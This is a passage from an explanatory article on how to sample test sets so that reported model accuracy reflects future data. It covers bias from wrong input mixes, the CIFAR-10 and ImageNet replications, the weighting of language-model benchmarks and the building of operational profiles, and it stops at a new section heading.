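# How to sample test sets that represent future data when the true distribution is unknown

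## What a test set estimates and what can go wrong

A test set is a collection of examples with known correct answers that developers hold back while building a machine-learning model. They run the finished model on it and count the mistakes, mainly to predict how the model will do on future inputs, which are called the target population. If the test examples differ from those inputs in ways that affect the model's accuracy, the reported accuracy can be off by several percentage points, and developers can't detect the error from the score alone.

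Developers usually split their data three ways. They fit the model's parameters to the training data, compare candidate versions on the validation data, and score the version they choose on the test data. The validation data are typically 10–20% of the training data, according to *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report for US defence evaluators. Developers need separate test data because choosing a version by its score makes that score unreliable. A developer who tries fifty versions on one test set and keeps the best has probably kept one that was partly lucky on those examples. Its test error will then underestimate the true error, "sometimes substantially", as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns.

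In the hypothetical example used below, an insurance company uses a model to read incoming documents, and each reading is either right or wrong. The model reads 98% of typed forms correctly, 90% of phone photos and 70% of handwritten pages. Over the coming year, 50% of the documents will be typed forms, 30% photos and 20% handwritten pages. These shares are called the mix. The model's accuracy on the target population is therefore 0.5 × 98% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The company knows none of these numbers, but it has an archive of old documents and enough money to label some of them.

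### The quantity wanted

Statisticians call the quantity the company is after the expected loss, or population risk:

R(f) = E[ ℓ( f(X), Y ) ]

Here f is the model, X an input, Y its correct answer, and ℓ the loss, a number for how bad one prediction is. E stands for the average over the target population. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is simply the error rate, 10% in the example. The test error is the same average over the n labelled examples in hand:

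R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

If the test examples come from the distribution that defines R, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss at any sample size, so its average over many repeated test sets equals the expected loss. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) states this result for one fixed model and distinguishes that model's expected loss from the average performance of all the models that a learning algorithm would produce from different training sets. Researchers need the average to compare algorithms, but a company about to deploy a particular model needs the expected loss of that model. From here on, we use the fixed-model version.

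Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together suffice for the test error to stand in for the expected error: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. A team can meet the first condition through discipline and the third by spending money on more examples. The second is harder to ensure because nobody can test it directly. Even when all three hold, they support conclusions only about the distribution that supplied the test data, which may not be the one the company cares about.

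Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that in social settings there is no true distribution to sample from. If the task is to predict who in the United States will commit a crime, for example, the "true" rates for people with a given set of attributes depend on whether the population covers ten years or twenty. Whether or not a true distribution exists, an accuracy figure refers to a population and a period that someone chose.

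Evaluators of language models often don't state that choice. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars because the benchmark includes only some of those questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

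### Bias and random fluctuation

An estimate can miss in two ways. It can be off on average, over all the test sets that the same procedure might have produced; that gap is the bias. It can also vary from one test set to the next, and the typical size of that variation is the standard error, the square root of the variance. The two add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the company draws its test set at random from the archive, where 75% of documents are typed forms, 20% are photos and only 5% are handwritten pages. The average score over repeated draws is 95%, so the bias is 5 points. With 100 labelled documents, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the typical total error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 5.5. With 10,000 documents, the standard error falls to 0.2 points, but the total error falls by less than half a point, to 5.0,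 because the bias is unchanged.

The variance shrinks because lucky and unlucky draws cancel: the variance of an average of n independent losses is the variance of a single loss divided by n. For the bias, an identity from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows what happens. Let S be 1 for each member of a population that ends up in the sample and 0 for the others, let L be its loss, and let N be the size of the population. Then

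sample average − population average = Cov(S, L) ÷ (n/N)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far being in the sample goes together with a high or low loss. Now double the sample but keep the same lopsided selection. Every member's chance of entering doubles, so on average the covariance doubles. The denominator doubles too, and the ratio stays where it was. The argument breaks down only when the sample takes in a large part of the population, which no test set for future inputs ever does.

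In Meng's example from the 2016 US presidential election, about 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) saying whether they would vote for Trump would carry no more information than a random sample of about 400, given a correlation of −0.005 between supporting him and reporting it. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found a similar failure by comparing surveys with official records in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week and by May 2021 overestimated first-dose vaccination by 17 percentage points, with error bars too small to see on a plot. A panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points then, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

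The same thing happens with AI systems. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used a dataset of conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true averages were known. They deliberately made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then computed averages as if the sample were random. The bias remained as they added labels, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the truth far less than 95% of the time. They had chosen the skew to produce a bias typical of an online opt-in survey. Adding a second model's predictions for the unlabelled responses didn't help, because the correction for that model's errors came from the same skewed labels.

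### From the target population to the labels

Survey statisticians have long used a framework called total survey error to trace such errors step by step. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024) adapt it to machine learning in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*. For a test set, errors can enter when the sampling frame is built to cover the target population, when the sample is drawn from the frame, and when the sample is labeled.

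The sampling frame is the list or stream from which the evaluator can draw. Coverage error occurs when the frame differs from the target population. At the insurance company, most handwritten pages go to branch offices and never reach the archive, so they make up 5% of the archive but will make up 20% of the coming year's pages. The archive may also contain forms that the company has since withdrawn. Drawing at random from a faulty frame does not remove the error. The Facebook survey drew at random, but only from active Facebook users, who then selected themselves further by choosing whether to answer.

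Drawing a sample from the frame can introduce two kinds of error. Sampling error is due to chance, and more examples reduce it. Selection bias arises when the chance of entering the sample is related to how well the model does, for instance because staff pick out pages that look clean. Non-response can also cause selection bias. If annotators set aside the pages they cannot decipher, the hardest inputs leave the test set after the draw. Similarly, the makers of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, dropped images whose labels the annotators disagreed on. This made the labels more accurate but, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, may have skewed the sample. They also report that when another team rebuilt the ImageNet test set by imitating the original collection procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking held. The team attributed the drop to subtle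 differences in how it had collected the data. If a deliberate copy can differ this much, there is little reason to trust a test set assembled from whatever data was available as a guide to absolute accuracy.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items. Readily available data made up all of the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in a further 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

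The last problem is measurement error in the labels. Puts and colleagues object to calling labels "ground truth", since the people who produce them make mistakes. If a clerk mistypes the correct answer for a page, the company counts a correct reading as a failure. Many evaluators of language models now use a second model as the judge, which adds its own error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 items from a safety benchmark and attributed 43.8% of the variance to the choice among three judge models, and another 16.7% to judges disagreeing over particular items. Averaging over several judges reduces the first part, but adding test items does not. Messing treats the judge's leaning as variance, which is right for an evaluator who might have picked any of the three. If an evaluator always uses the same judge,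 its leaning is a bias that shifts every test result by the same amount.

### The future as a further link

All of this would apply even to a population that already exists. A test set must also represent future data, which nobody can sample yet.

Puts and colleagues take up an example that the statistician W. Edwards Deming used in the 1940s. A machine makes bolts, and the factory packs them in boxes of 100. Inspecting every bolt in a box gives the exact number of defective bolts in that box. It gives only an estimate of how many the machine produces on average, because the box is a sample of the machine's output and the machine may wear. Similarly, a company that tests a model on its archive can measure performance on the archive as precisely as it likes, but it wants to know how the model will perform on future data.

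Developers usually split one body of data at random into training and test sets, which hides any gap between that data and future data. Both sets come from the same distribution, so a good test score shows only that the model works on more data of the same kind. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, quotes Bruce Hoadley's remark that the test sample should represent the future population but "is usually a random sample of the current population".

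The standard theory of classification assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the data used to build the model. Hand suspects that this assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". One reason is drift. In Hand's data on 92,258 customers who took out 24-month personal loans from a large UK bank between 1993 and 1997, a fixed rule for spotting bad risks did worse over time, so the customers must have changed. In a related comparison, a decision tree at first beat a simple linear rule, but its lead had begun to fade by around the 40,000th customer. That is roughly when the bank could first have used the tree, because it takes two years to learn who repays a two-year loan.

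The other reason is selection. A bank finds out whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, so its records contain no outcomes for rejected applicants, although future applicants will include people like them. Medical data have a similar defect because age, income and other factors affect who seeks treatment at a given hospital.

Hand offers the "more often incorrect" judgement as a suspicion. The cases behind it come largely from consumer credit, where prices and advertising keep changing who applies, so they can't be used to estimate how often the assumption of an unchanged distribution fails. Later evidence from at least one other area points the same way. Höltgen and Williamson cite work on US census data in which models that predict income lose accuracy with each year after the one their training data came from. It seems sensible to expect evaluators to justify assuming that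 the distribution is unchanged.

### Diversity as a proposed remedy

One way to handle an unknown future distribution is to make the test set diverse. Brown and colleagues recommend this to defence evaluators, who often have little information about what data a model will meet in the field. They argue that a test set with low diversity is likely to bias the estimated error in an unknown direction, and that more diversity reduces this bias, while more examples reduce the variance. They illustrate this with a hypothetical plot, not experimental results. As the test sets in the plot grow, the estimates from two poorly sampled sets settle on wrong values, one too high and one too low, while the estimate from a more diverse set settles near the true value.

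In the insurance example, omitting one kind of document can bias the score in either direction. The true figure is 90%, but the expected score is 95% if an otherwise faithful test set omits the handwritten pages and 82% if it omits the typed forms. An evaluator who does not know which kinds are hard cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low. Brown and colleagues say a test set should be varied and should also reflect how likely each characteristic is to occur. They concede that the bias from misjudging either the range of inputs or their likelihood "is difficult to quantify".

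## How a wrong assumption about the data biases reported accuracy

When a test set has the wrong mix of inputs, the error in reported accuracy depends on how far the share of each kind of input is from its future share and how much the model's accuracy differs between kinds.

The insurance example needs new figures here, because it now has to compare two models. These figures stay fixed from now on.

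| | Share of test set | Share of future documents | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed forms | 70% | 40% | 95% | 90% |
| Phone photos | 25% | 40% | 80% | 84% |
| Handwritten pages | 5% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| **All documents, test mix** | | | 89% | 87.25% |
| **All documents, future mix** | | | 80% | 82.6% |

### The bias from a wrong mix

Let tₖ be the share of kind k in the test set, pₖ its share in the target population, and aₖ the model's accuracy on it. Over repeated samples the test score averages Σ tₖaₖ, while the company wants Σ pₖaₖ. The difference is the bias:

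bias = Σ (tₖ − pₖ) × aₖ

For model A, this is 0.30 × 0.95 − 0.15 × 0.80 − 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.09, the difference between 89% and 80%.

The differences in share always add up to zero, because each set of shares adds up to one. So if a model has the same accuracy on every kind, the terms cancel and the bias is zero, however wrong the mix. An evaluator can therefore ignore an excess of forms from one region if the model is equally accurate on every region's forms. The formula also limits how large the bias can be. Here 30% of the test set would have to move to other kinds to correct the mix, and accuracy differs by 45 points between the best and worst kinds, so the bias can't exceed 0.30 × 45 = 13.5 points.

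A wrong mix can also give the right accuracy by luck. A test set of 60% typed forms, 10% photos and 30% handwriting has far too few photos, yet model A would score exactly the correct 80% on it, because the surplus of easy typed forms offsets the surplus of hard handwritten pages. Model B would score 81.9% on the same set instead of the correct 82.6%. So if a company finds that its old test score was right for one model, it can't conclude that the mix was right.

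All this assumes that the model does equally well on the test photos and on next year's photos. Suppose the archive's photos are sharper, so that model A reads 86% of them correctly. The test score then rises by another 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points. In general, if bₖ is the accuracy on the test examples of kind k, the full bias is

bias = Σ (tₖ − pₖ) × aₖ + Σ tₖ × (bₖ − aₖ)

Correcting the shares removes only the first sum. If the company reweights its test set to the future mix, photos count for 40% of the score instead of 25%, and the error from their sharpness grows from 1.5 points to 2.4. The total error still falls, from 10.5 points to 2.4.

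In *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) simulated two overlapping classes of points and labelled 30 points at a chosen distance from the boundary between the classes. They then estimated a classifier's accuracy from those 30 points by cross-validation, which tests the classifier on each part of the data after training it on the rest. The estimate was far below the true accuracy when the points were close to the boundary, where the classes overlap, and tended to be too high when they were far from it.

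An evaluator who samples each kind of data separately can choose its share of the test set directly. If the evaluator can't settle on one future mix, they can report the range of accuracies across several mixes.

### When the wrong mix picks the wrong model

Model A beats model B by 1.75 points on the test set, so the company would choose model A, but model B is ahead by 2.6 points on next year's documents.

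The bias formula explains the reversal when applied to the accuracy gap between the two models. Model A leads by 5 points on typed forms and trails by 4 on photos and 15 on handwriting. The bias in its lead is 0.30 × 5 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.15 × 15 = 4.35 points, which turns a deficit of 2.6 points on future documents into a lead of 1.75 on the test set. A larger test set with the same mix would only make the company more confident in the worse model. A smaller shift in the mix would also have reversed the ranking. If the mix moves steadily from the test shares towards the future ones, the two models draw level about 40% of the way along, when handwriting makes up 11% of documents.

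Rankings are sometimes safer than absolute scores. If one model is at least as good as another on every kind of page, no change in the mix can put it behind. But the ranking can change when models have different weaknesses, as here, where one is better at clean print and the other at messy pages.

### How a small correlation produces a large error

The mix formula needs a list of kinds. Meng's identity, which the previous section gave as a covariance divided by the sampled fraction, needs none. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Being in the sample is a yes-or-no variable, so if the sample takes a fraction f of the population, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

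error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. With simple random sampling, ρ differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N, which is 0.001 in a population of a million.

Model A is right on each of next year's documents with probability 0.8, so the standard deviation σ of its outcomes is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and a nine-point error is 0.225 standard deviations. If the test set were a biased sample of 1% of those documents, a correlation of only 0.023 between a document being in the test set and the model getting it right would produce that error. A random sample of n documents has a standard error of σ/√n, which equals nine points when n is about 20. A test set with this bias, even one with thousands of documents, therefore estimates accuracy about as well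 as 20 documents drawn at random from next year's.

Kawano and colleagues drew a deliberately skewed sample from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 language model responses from 1 to 100. Responses that users chose to continue with averaged 81.7, and the others averaged 54.1. The researchers sampled chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones. When they labelled 5% of the responses, about 3,400, the correlation between whether a response was labelled and its rating had a magnitude of 0.029. Multiplying that correlation, which most analysts would dismiss as small, by √(0.95/0.05), or 4.36, gives an error of about 0.13 standard deviations. By the same calculation as above, the 3,400 labels gave an estimate about as accurate as 63 labels drawn at random would.

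The mix formula gives the same error in rating points. The sampling settings imply that chosen responses made up about 39% of all responses, but they made up only about 25% of the labelled ones. Multiplying that shortfall by the 27.6-point gap in ratings shows that the average rating is nearly 4 points too low.

As before, labelling more responses doesn't reduce the error. Raising the budget from 5% to 20% lowers the square root in the identity from 4.36 to 2 but raises the correlation from 0.029 to about 0.063, so their product stays at 0.13 while the intervals shrink. Kawano and colleagues estimated a separate average for each of 63 combinations of language model and conversation type, which leaves about 54 labels per combination at a 5% budget. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that a nominal 95% interval would contain the truth about 84% of the time at the 5% budget and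 about 45% at 20%.

The identity can't be used as a correction, because computing ρ requires the outcomes of the examples that nobody labelled. Kawano and colleagues argue that, for selection in general, nobody can confirm from the labels alone how the sample was skewed or whether a fix has worked, so they recommend starting from a probability sample. The identity also strictly applies only to a sample from the population of interest. An archive isn't a sample of next year's documents, so the mix formula with both of its sums is the better guide there.

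### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

These calculations require knowing the true accuracy on each kind. In practice, the closest thing to a direct measurement is to build a second test set by the same procedure as the first and compare the scores. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) did this for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck.

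The creators of CIFAR-10 took its images from a larger collection in which every image has a keyword. The replicators found the keyword of each original image and drew about 2,000 new images with keywords in the same proportions. Matching these proportions mattered because the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth_bomber". One author picked candidate images, as the student annotators had done for the original, and another reviewed them. No one ran a model on the new images until the set was finished.

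All 30 models did worse on the new images. Two widely used designs, VGG and ResNet, fell from about 93% to about 85%, and the best model fell from 97% to 93%. The models' ranking hardly changed. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) later reported tests of more models on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and the ImageNet replication mentioned earlier, where it fell by 11 to 14 points.

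A drop like this has three possible sources. One is chance, but with 2,000 images the margin of error was only about 1.2 points. Another is that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. In that case, the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained least on the new images. Instead they gained most, with each extra point on the old test set matched by about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The paper acknowledges that tuning could still account for an equal drop in every model's accuracy, but it considers the third source, a difference between the old and new distributions, the main one.

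They also tested several explanations on CIFAR-10. Near-copies of training images in the old test set could account for at most one point of the gap between old and new scores. Retuning a VGG model raised its score on the new images only from 85.25% to 85.84%. Cross-validation on the original data gave scores close to the original ones, because random splits of one dataset all share its skew.

In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues illustrate what may have happened with a simple explanation, which is the mix formula with two kinds of image. Some images are easy, and every model makes κ times as many mistakes on the hard ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that κ is 10 and that hard images made up 5% of the old test set. A model with 93% accuracy would fall to 85% if the hard share rose to about 23%. The ranking would stay the same because the better model is better on both kinds. The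 explanation, which is offered only as an illustration, doesn't fit exactly, since it implies that every model's error rate grows by the same factor, and the real factors ranged from 1.7 to about 3.

With ImageNet, the researchers could deliberately vary the difficulty of the test set. They showed candidate images to paid annotators and recorded each image's selection frequency, the fraction of annotators who selected it as an example of its class. From the same pool of candidates, they built three test sets of 10,000 images each, removing any wrong labels they found.

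| How Recht and colleagues chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Switching among the three sampling rules changed average accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the spread across nearly all the neural networks tested. All three rules produced reasonable sets of ImageNet photographs, and a reader who saw only one of the scores could not tell which rule had been used.

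The first set in the table shows the largest drop in accuracy, even though its selection frequencies match the original's (0.73 against 0.71). *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of this drop to the matching itself. Each selection frequency came from about ten annotators, so it was a noisy estimate. The candidate pool contained many poor images, whereas the original ImageNet images had already been filtered. Among images that nine out of ten annotators selected, a candidate was therefore more likely than an original to be a mediocre image that scored high by chance.

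The problem is similar to matching coins by their past flips. Suppose you have a pile of coins that always land heads and a large pile of fair coins, and you flip each coin ten times. A few of the fair coins will land heads every time. Their results will be identical to those of the rigged coins, and only new flips would show the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new annotations from 40 annotators per image. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2%, and the supposedly matched ones 80.7%. Engstrom and colleagues also reanalysed the replication team's data and found that matching on five annotators instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise was the cause. In their simplest mathematical model, which assumes a particular spread of image quality, the noise from matching on ten annotators makes the test set behave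 like a mix of 71% correctly matched images and 29% images straight from the unfiltered pool. With 40 annotators, the unfiltered share would be 9%.

They then estimated how much of the drop would remain if the true selection frequencies matched. Reweighting with the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, and two methods of correcting for the remaining noise cut it to 4.6 and to 3.6 ± 1.5. By all three estimates, the replication's selection procedure accounts for at least half of the drop. The rest may shrink further, because the analysis does not account for differences in how readily annotators select images. After the correction, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one. The ImageNet results therefore no longer show newer models losing less, but they still show no sign that tuning had overfit models to the old test set.

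The reply changes the interpretation of the 2019 result but does not vindicate the original scores. The models did perform worse on those images, and the two teams agree that accuracy depends heavily on selection frequency. Using a noisy measurement to match a test set to a target can bias the reported accuracy. Suppose the insurance company learns that next year's handwriting will be messier than its archive's, and it picks archive pages that one clerk has rated as messy. Some of those pages are tidy ones that the clerk misjudged, so the test set will be tidier than intended and the measured accuracy too high. Ratings from a second clerk that were not used to select the pages would reveal the problem.

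### Language-model benchmarks

Most benchmarks for language models count every question equally, which assumes that future questions will have the same mix as those the benchmark's makers happened to collect. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested how much this assumption matters in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, using four benchmarks and between 8 and 14 models on each. The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

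In one test, researchers drew 100,000 random sets of weights for the questions and recomputed every score. A model's score could move by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and by up to 3% on the fourth, a news summarization benchmark. The top two models on ANLI, a benchmark of logical inference, swapped places under about half of the weightings, while there were practically no reversals on the summarization benchmark.

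These figures are weaker evidence about the effect of the mix than they seem. Giving each question its own random weight has almost the same effect as redrawing the questions by chance, and statisticians use this method, called the Bayesian bootstrap, for that purpose. With ANLI's 1,200 questions and an accuracy near 60%, it moves a score by about 1.4 points in a typical draw and by about 6 in the most extreme of 100,000 draws, which is roughly the spread Ailem and colleagues report. The top two models swapped places in half of the draws, which means they were practically tied. A change in the mix is different because it raises or lowers the weights of many similar questions together.

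Their other test comes closer to that. They grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then either kept one question per group or weighted questions by their distance from the group's centre. Some models moved by as many as five places in the rankings. These weights still don't match any real user's mix of questions, and keeping one question per group also shrinks the test and adds noise. The results show that rankings on some benchmarks are fragile, but not which ranking a particular user should trust.

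On ANLI, similarity between annotators' explanations of why a model had failed on two questions predicted that models would do equally well on both, but similarity in the questions' wording did not. In several of those explanations, annotators wrote that the model had not done the arithmetic. The bias formula depends on differences in accuracy between groups, so an evaluator who groups inputs by topic may miss the differences that produce the bias.

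This problem is worse in safety tests, because their makers choose inputs that are unlike ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for checking whether a model refuses, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chats. On a measure of shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the chats, so they don't give a consistent picture of what users ask.

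Kaur notes that the chats are a sample of ordinary use, while a safety test is mostly about deliberate attacks. The benchmarks could be far from everyday conversation and still close to what attackers type, as their designers intended. Checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The bias also depends on how much the model's reliability varies with phrasing, not only on the distance between texts. If a model refuses harmful requests equally reliably however people phrase them, the distance causes no bias.

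A more basic problem arises when the test set omits a kind of input entirely. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, its harm rate on prompts of that sort is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But if 5% of the requests it receives in use are of a kind the benchmark omits, the test contains no information about how the model handles them. The overall harm rate could then be as high as 5.5%, even if the 0.57% limit holds for all other requests. Adding more prompts of the kind already tested would lower the 0.57% limit but would not reduce the uncertainty about the omitted 5%.

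## Defining the future data and listing what can be sampled

Before drawing any examples, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one example, which period and users the accuracy figure is for, where to get the examples, which to exclude, and how to divide the rest into kinds with an expected share for each. A team that uses the most convenient dataset makes all these decisions without noticing. For the insurance company, that would mean drawing at random from the archive, which is how model A scored 89% when its accuracy on next year's documents is 80%.

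### Units, periods and exclusions

The unit is whatever the accuracy figure counts. The company could count documents or whole claims, but a manager planning how many clerks to keep needs the figure for claims. Model A reads 80% of next year's documents correctly. If each claim contains four documents and errors are independent, only about 41% of claims will go through without a mistake. In practice, the figure would be somewhat higher because errors cluster, as when a customer with bad handwriting writes every page badly.

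Evaluators of chatbots and agents choose either a single prompt or a whole conversation or task as the sampling unit. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which proposes a way to assess systems made of several language models, uses one complete input to the workflow. In medicine the unit could be a scan, a patient or a hospital. A developer who wants to know how a model will perform at new hospitals has only as many independent units as there are hospitals in the test set, even with thousands of scans from each.

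The company chooses the coming year as its period, and its users are everyone who will send it documents. A single month would give a different mix of documents, since people send more photos of dented cars after a hailstorm.

Excluding pages from the test set does no harm if the company applies the same rule when it uses the model. If software will remove blank pages before they reach the model, the evaluator should remove them too. Illegible pages belong in the test set unless a clerk will remove them next year before the model sees them.

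The company's sampling frame is its archive, which has both kinds of coverage error. It has undercoverage because it lacks most of the handwriting, and overcoverage because it still holds withdrawn forms. The company can correct some of this error by adding a second frame, for example by asking its branches to scan every page they receive for a few weeks.

Some test sets are meant to show whether a change broke something, not to represent future inputs. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) recommends that developers of language-model applications keep 50 to 200 cases that cover known ways of failing and rerun them after every change. The pass rate on such a set is not an estimate of accuracy in use, and Commey notes that the paper's own suites are too small for that purpose.

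### Choosing the strata

When a test set has the wrong mix of inputs, the resulting bias depends on how much accuracy differs between kinds of input, so the strata should separate easy inputs from hard ones. *More Agents, More Reliable?* builds strata from features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. For military sensors, Brown and colleagues suggest using the target's size, colour and material, the sensor's location and sensitivity, and conditions such as weather and time of day.

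Someone also has to be able to estimate each stratum's future share. "Messy handwriting" would predict model A's errors better than "handwriting" does, but the company has no count of messy pages, while the branches can count handwritten ones.

Dividing the data by many features quickly produces too many groups to sample well. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), a profile of how people use a language model needs frequencies for combinations of intent, language, expertise, history, document type and retrieval conditions. Even three levels for each of these six features give 729 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 examples would average about 1.4 per combination.

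### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. A telephone switch can fail in thousands of ways, but customers notice only the failures in functions they use. In 1993, John Musa, who managed software at Bell Labs, described the operational profile, a complete list of the things people do with a system and the probability of each. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives the example of a call-forwarding service with 500 test cases. Processing a fax call made up 17% of use, so 85 of the cases tested it.

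*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applies the idea to machine learning. It defines a classifier's unreliability as R(f), the expected error rate given earlier, with inputs drawn from the operational profile.

Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, give five steps for writing a profile: identify who or what starts each operation, list the operations, have experts review the list, find how often each operation occurs, and divide each frequency by the total. At the insurance company, the first two steps produce six types of document from customers, brokers, repair shops and doctors. The reviewers then look for gaps. Musa and Williams warn against forgetting administrators and housekeeping work, which here might mean staff feeding old files through the model during a computer migration. Suppose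 the company has no plans to do this, and the counts are as follows.

| Document | Kind | Per week in the archive | Per week next year | Share next year | Source of next year's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' applications | Typed | 4,200 | 4,200 | 24% | Archive log |
| Customers' claim forms | Typed | 2,800 | 2,800 | 16% | Archive log |
| Customers' receipts | Photo | 750 | 5,250 | 30% | Pilot of a new phone app |
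| Repair shops' estimates | Photo | 1,750 | 1,750 | 10% | Archive log |
| Claim forms from branches | Handwritten | 500 | 2,800 | 16% | Count of branch post |
| Doctors' notes | Handwritten | 0 | 700 | 4% | Claims staff's estimate |
| **All documents** | | 10,000 | 17,500 | 100% | |

Adding up these counts by kind gives the same archive and future mixes as before and shows why the two differ. The number of typed forms stays the same, but their share falls because a phone app will bring in more photos and because the company is now counting handwritten pages that it used to overlook.

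Musa designed the method to find faults, and its rule for choosing variants doesn't suit accuracy estimates. Within each operation, testers choose among the possible variants with equal probability. If one photo in twenty is blurred, a tester following this rule would still make half the photos blurred. This helps find failures but gives a poor estimate of how often they will happen. An evaluator who wants an accuracy figure should draw cases at random within each operation, or record the unequal chances of selection and correct for them.

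### Where the shares come from

The share assigned to each type of question can matter more than the choice of model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no usage data, so it set many of its shares in proportion to the sizes of the benchmark datasets, but it warns that this substitute doesn't suit real deployments. On two of its reading-comprehension sets, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. If 90% of future questions resemble the first set and 10% resemble the second, the average is 87%. With those shares reversed, it is 59%.

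Usage logs are the natural starting point because they contain many real inputs, but they cover only what current users did with the current system. For example, customers may have stopped sending photos because the old software kept rejecting them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* adds that important groups of tasks may be too rare in the logs to measure, that privacy rules limit what evaluators can use, and that the users who leave feedback may be unusual. Developers who resample chat logs to predict how a new model will behave face all of these problems.

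Official statistics cover people who aren't users yet. An insurer, for example, can get figures on every driver in a country, not just its own customers. But statistical agencies define their categories for other purposes and publish the figures late. The insurer can use a census to estimate how many of its customers are over 75, but it still has to guess how many of them will write by hand.

Expert judgement can fill such gaps. Musa and Williams suggest the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This reduces the influence of the most outspoken expert, but the experts still can't list a kind of document that none of them has seen. Musa also points out that a company's business staff have often already estimated usage to justify the product.

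A pilot deployment replaces guesses with real inputs. At Bell Labs, *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) compared the reliability expected from testing with the reliability measured in a beta test. It attributed the gap to a difference in operational profile and discussed changing the testing process in response. But pilots are small, and their users are rarely typical. Suppose the insurer tries its phone app in a region with a tenth of its customers and receives 525 receipts a week. Multiplying by ten gives the 5,250 in the table, but if the region is a city full of young drivers, the true number could be half that.

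This mistake would not affect model A's overall accuracy, because its accuracy on photos happens to be the same, 80%. But if the branches had sent only half as many handwritten pages as expected, its overall accuracy would be 83.3%. An evaluator with little time should therefore check the shares of the kinds on which accuracy is furthest from the average.

Simulation can generate inputs that nobody has collected, such as photos taken in fog or a form the company will introduce next spring. It doesn't show how common those inputs will be, because the person running the simulation chooses the proportion of foggy photos.

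### When no users exist yet

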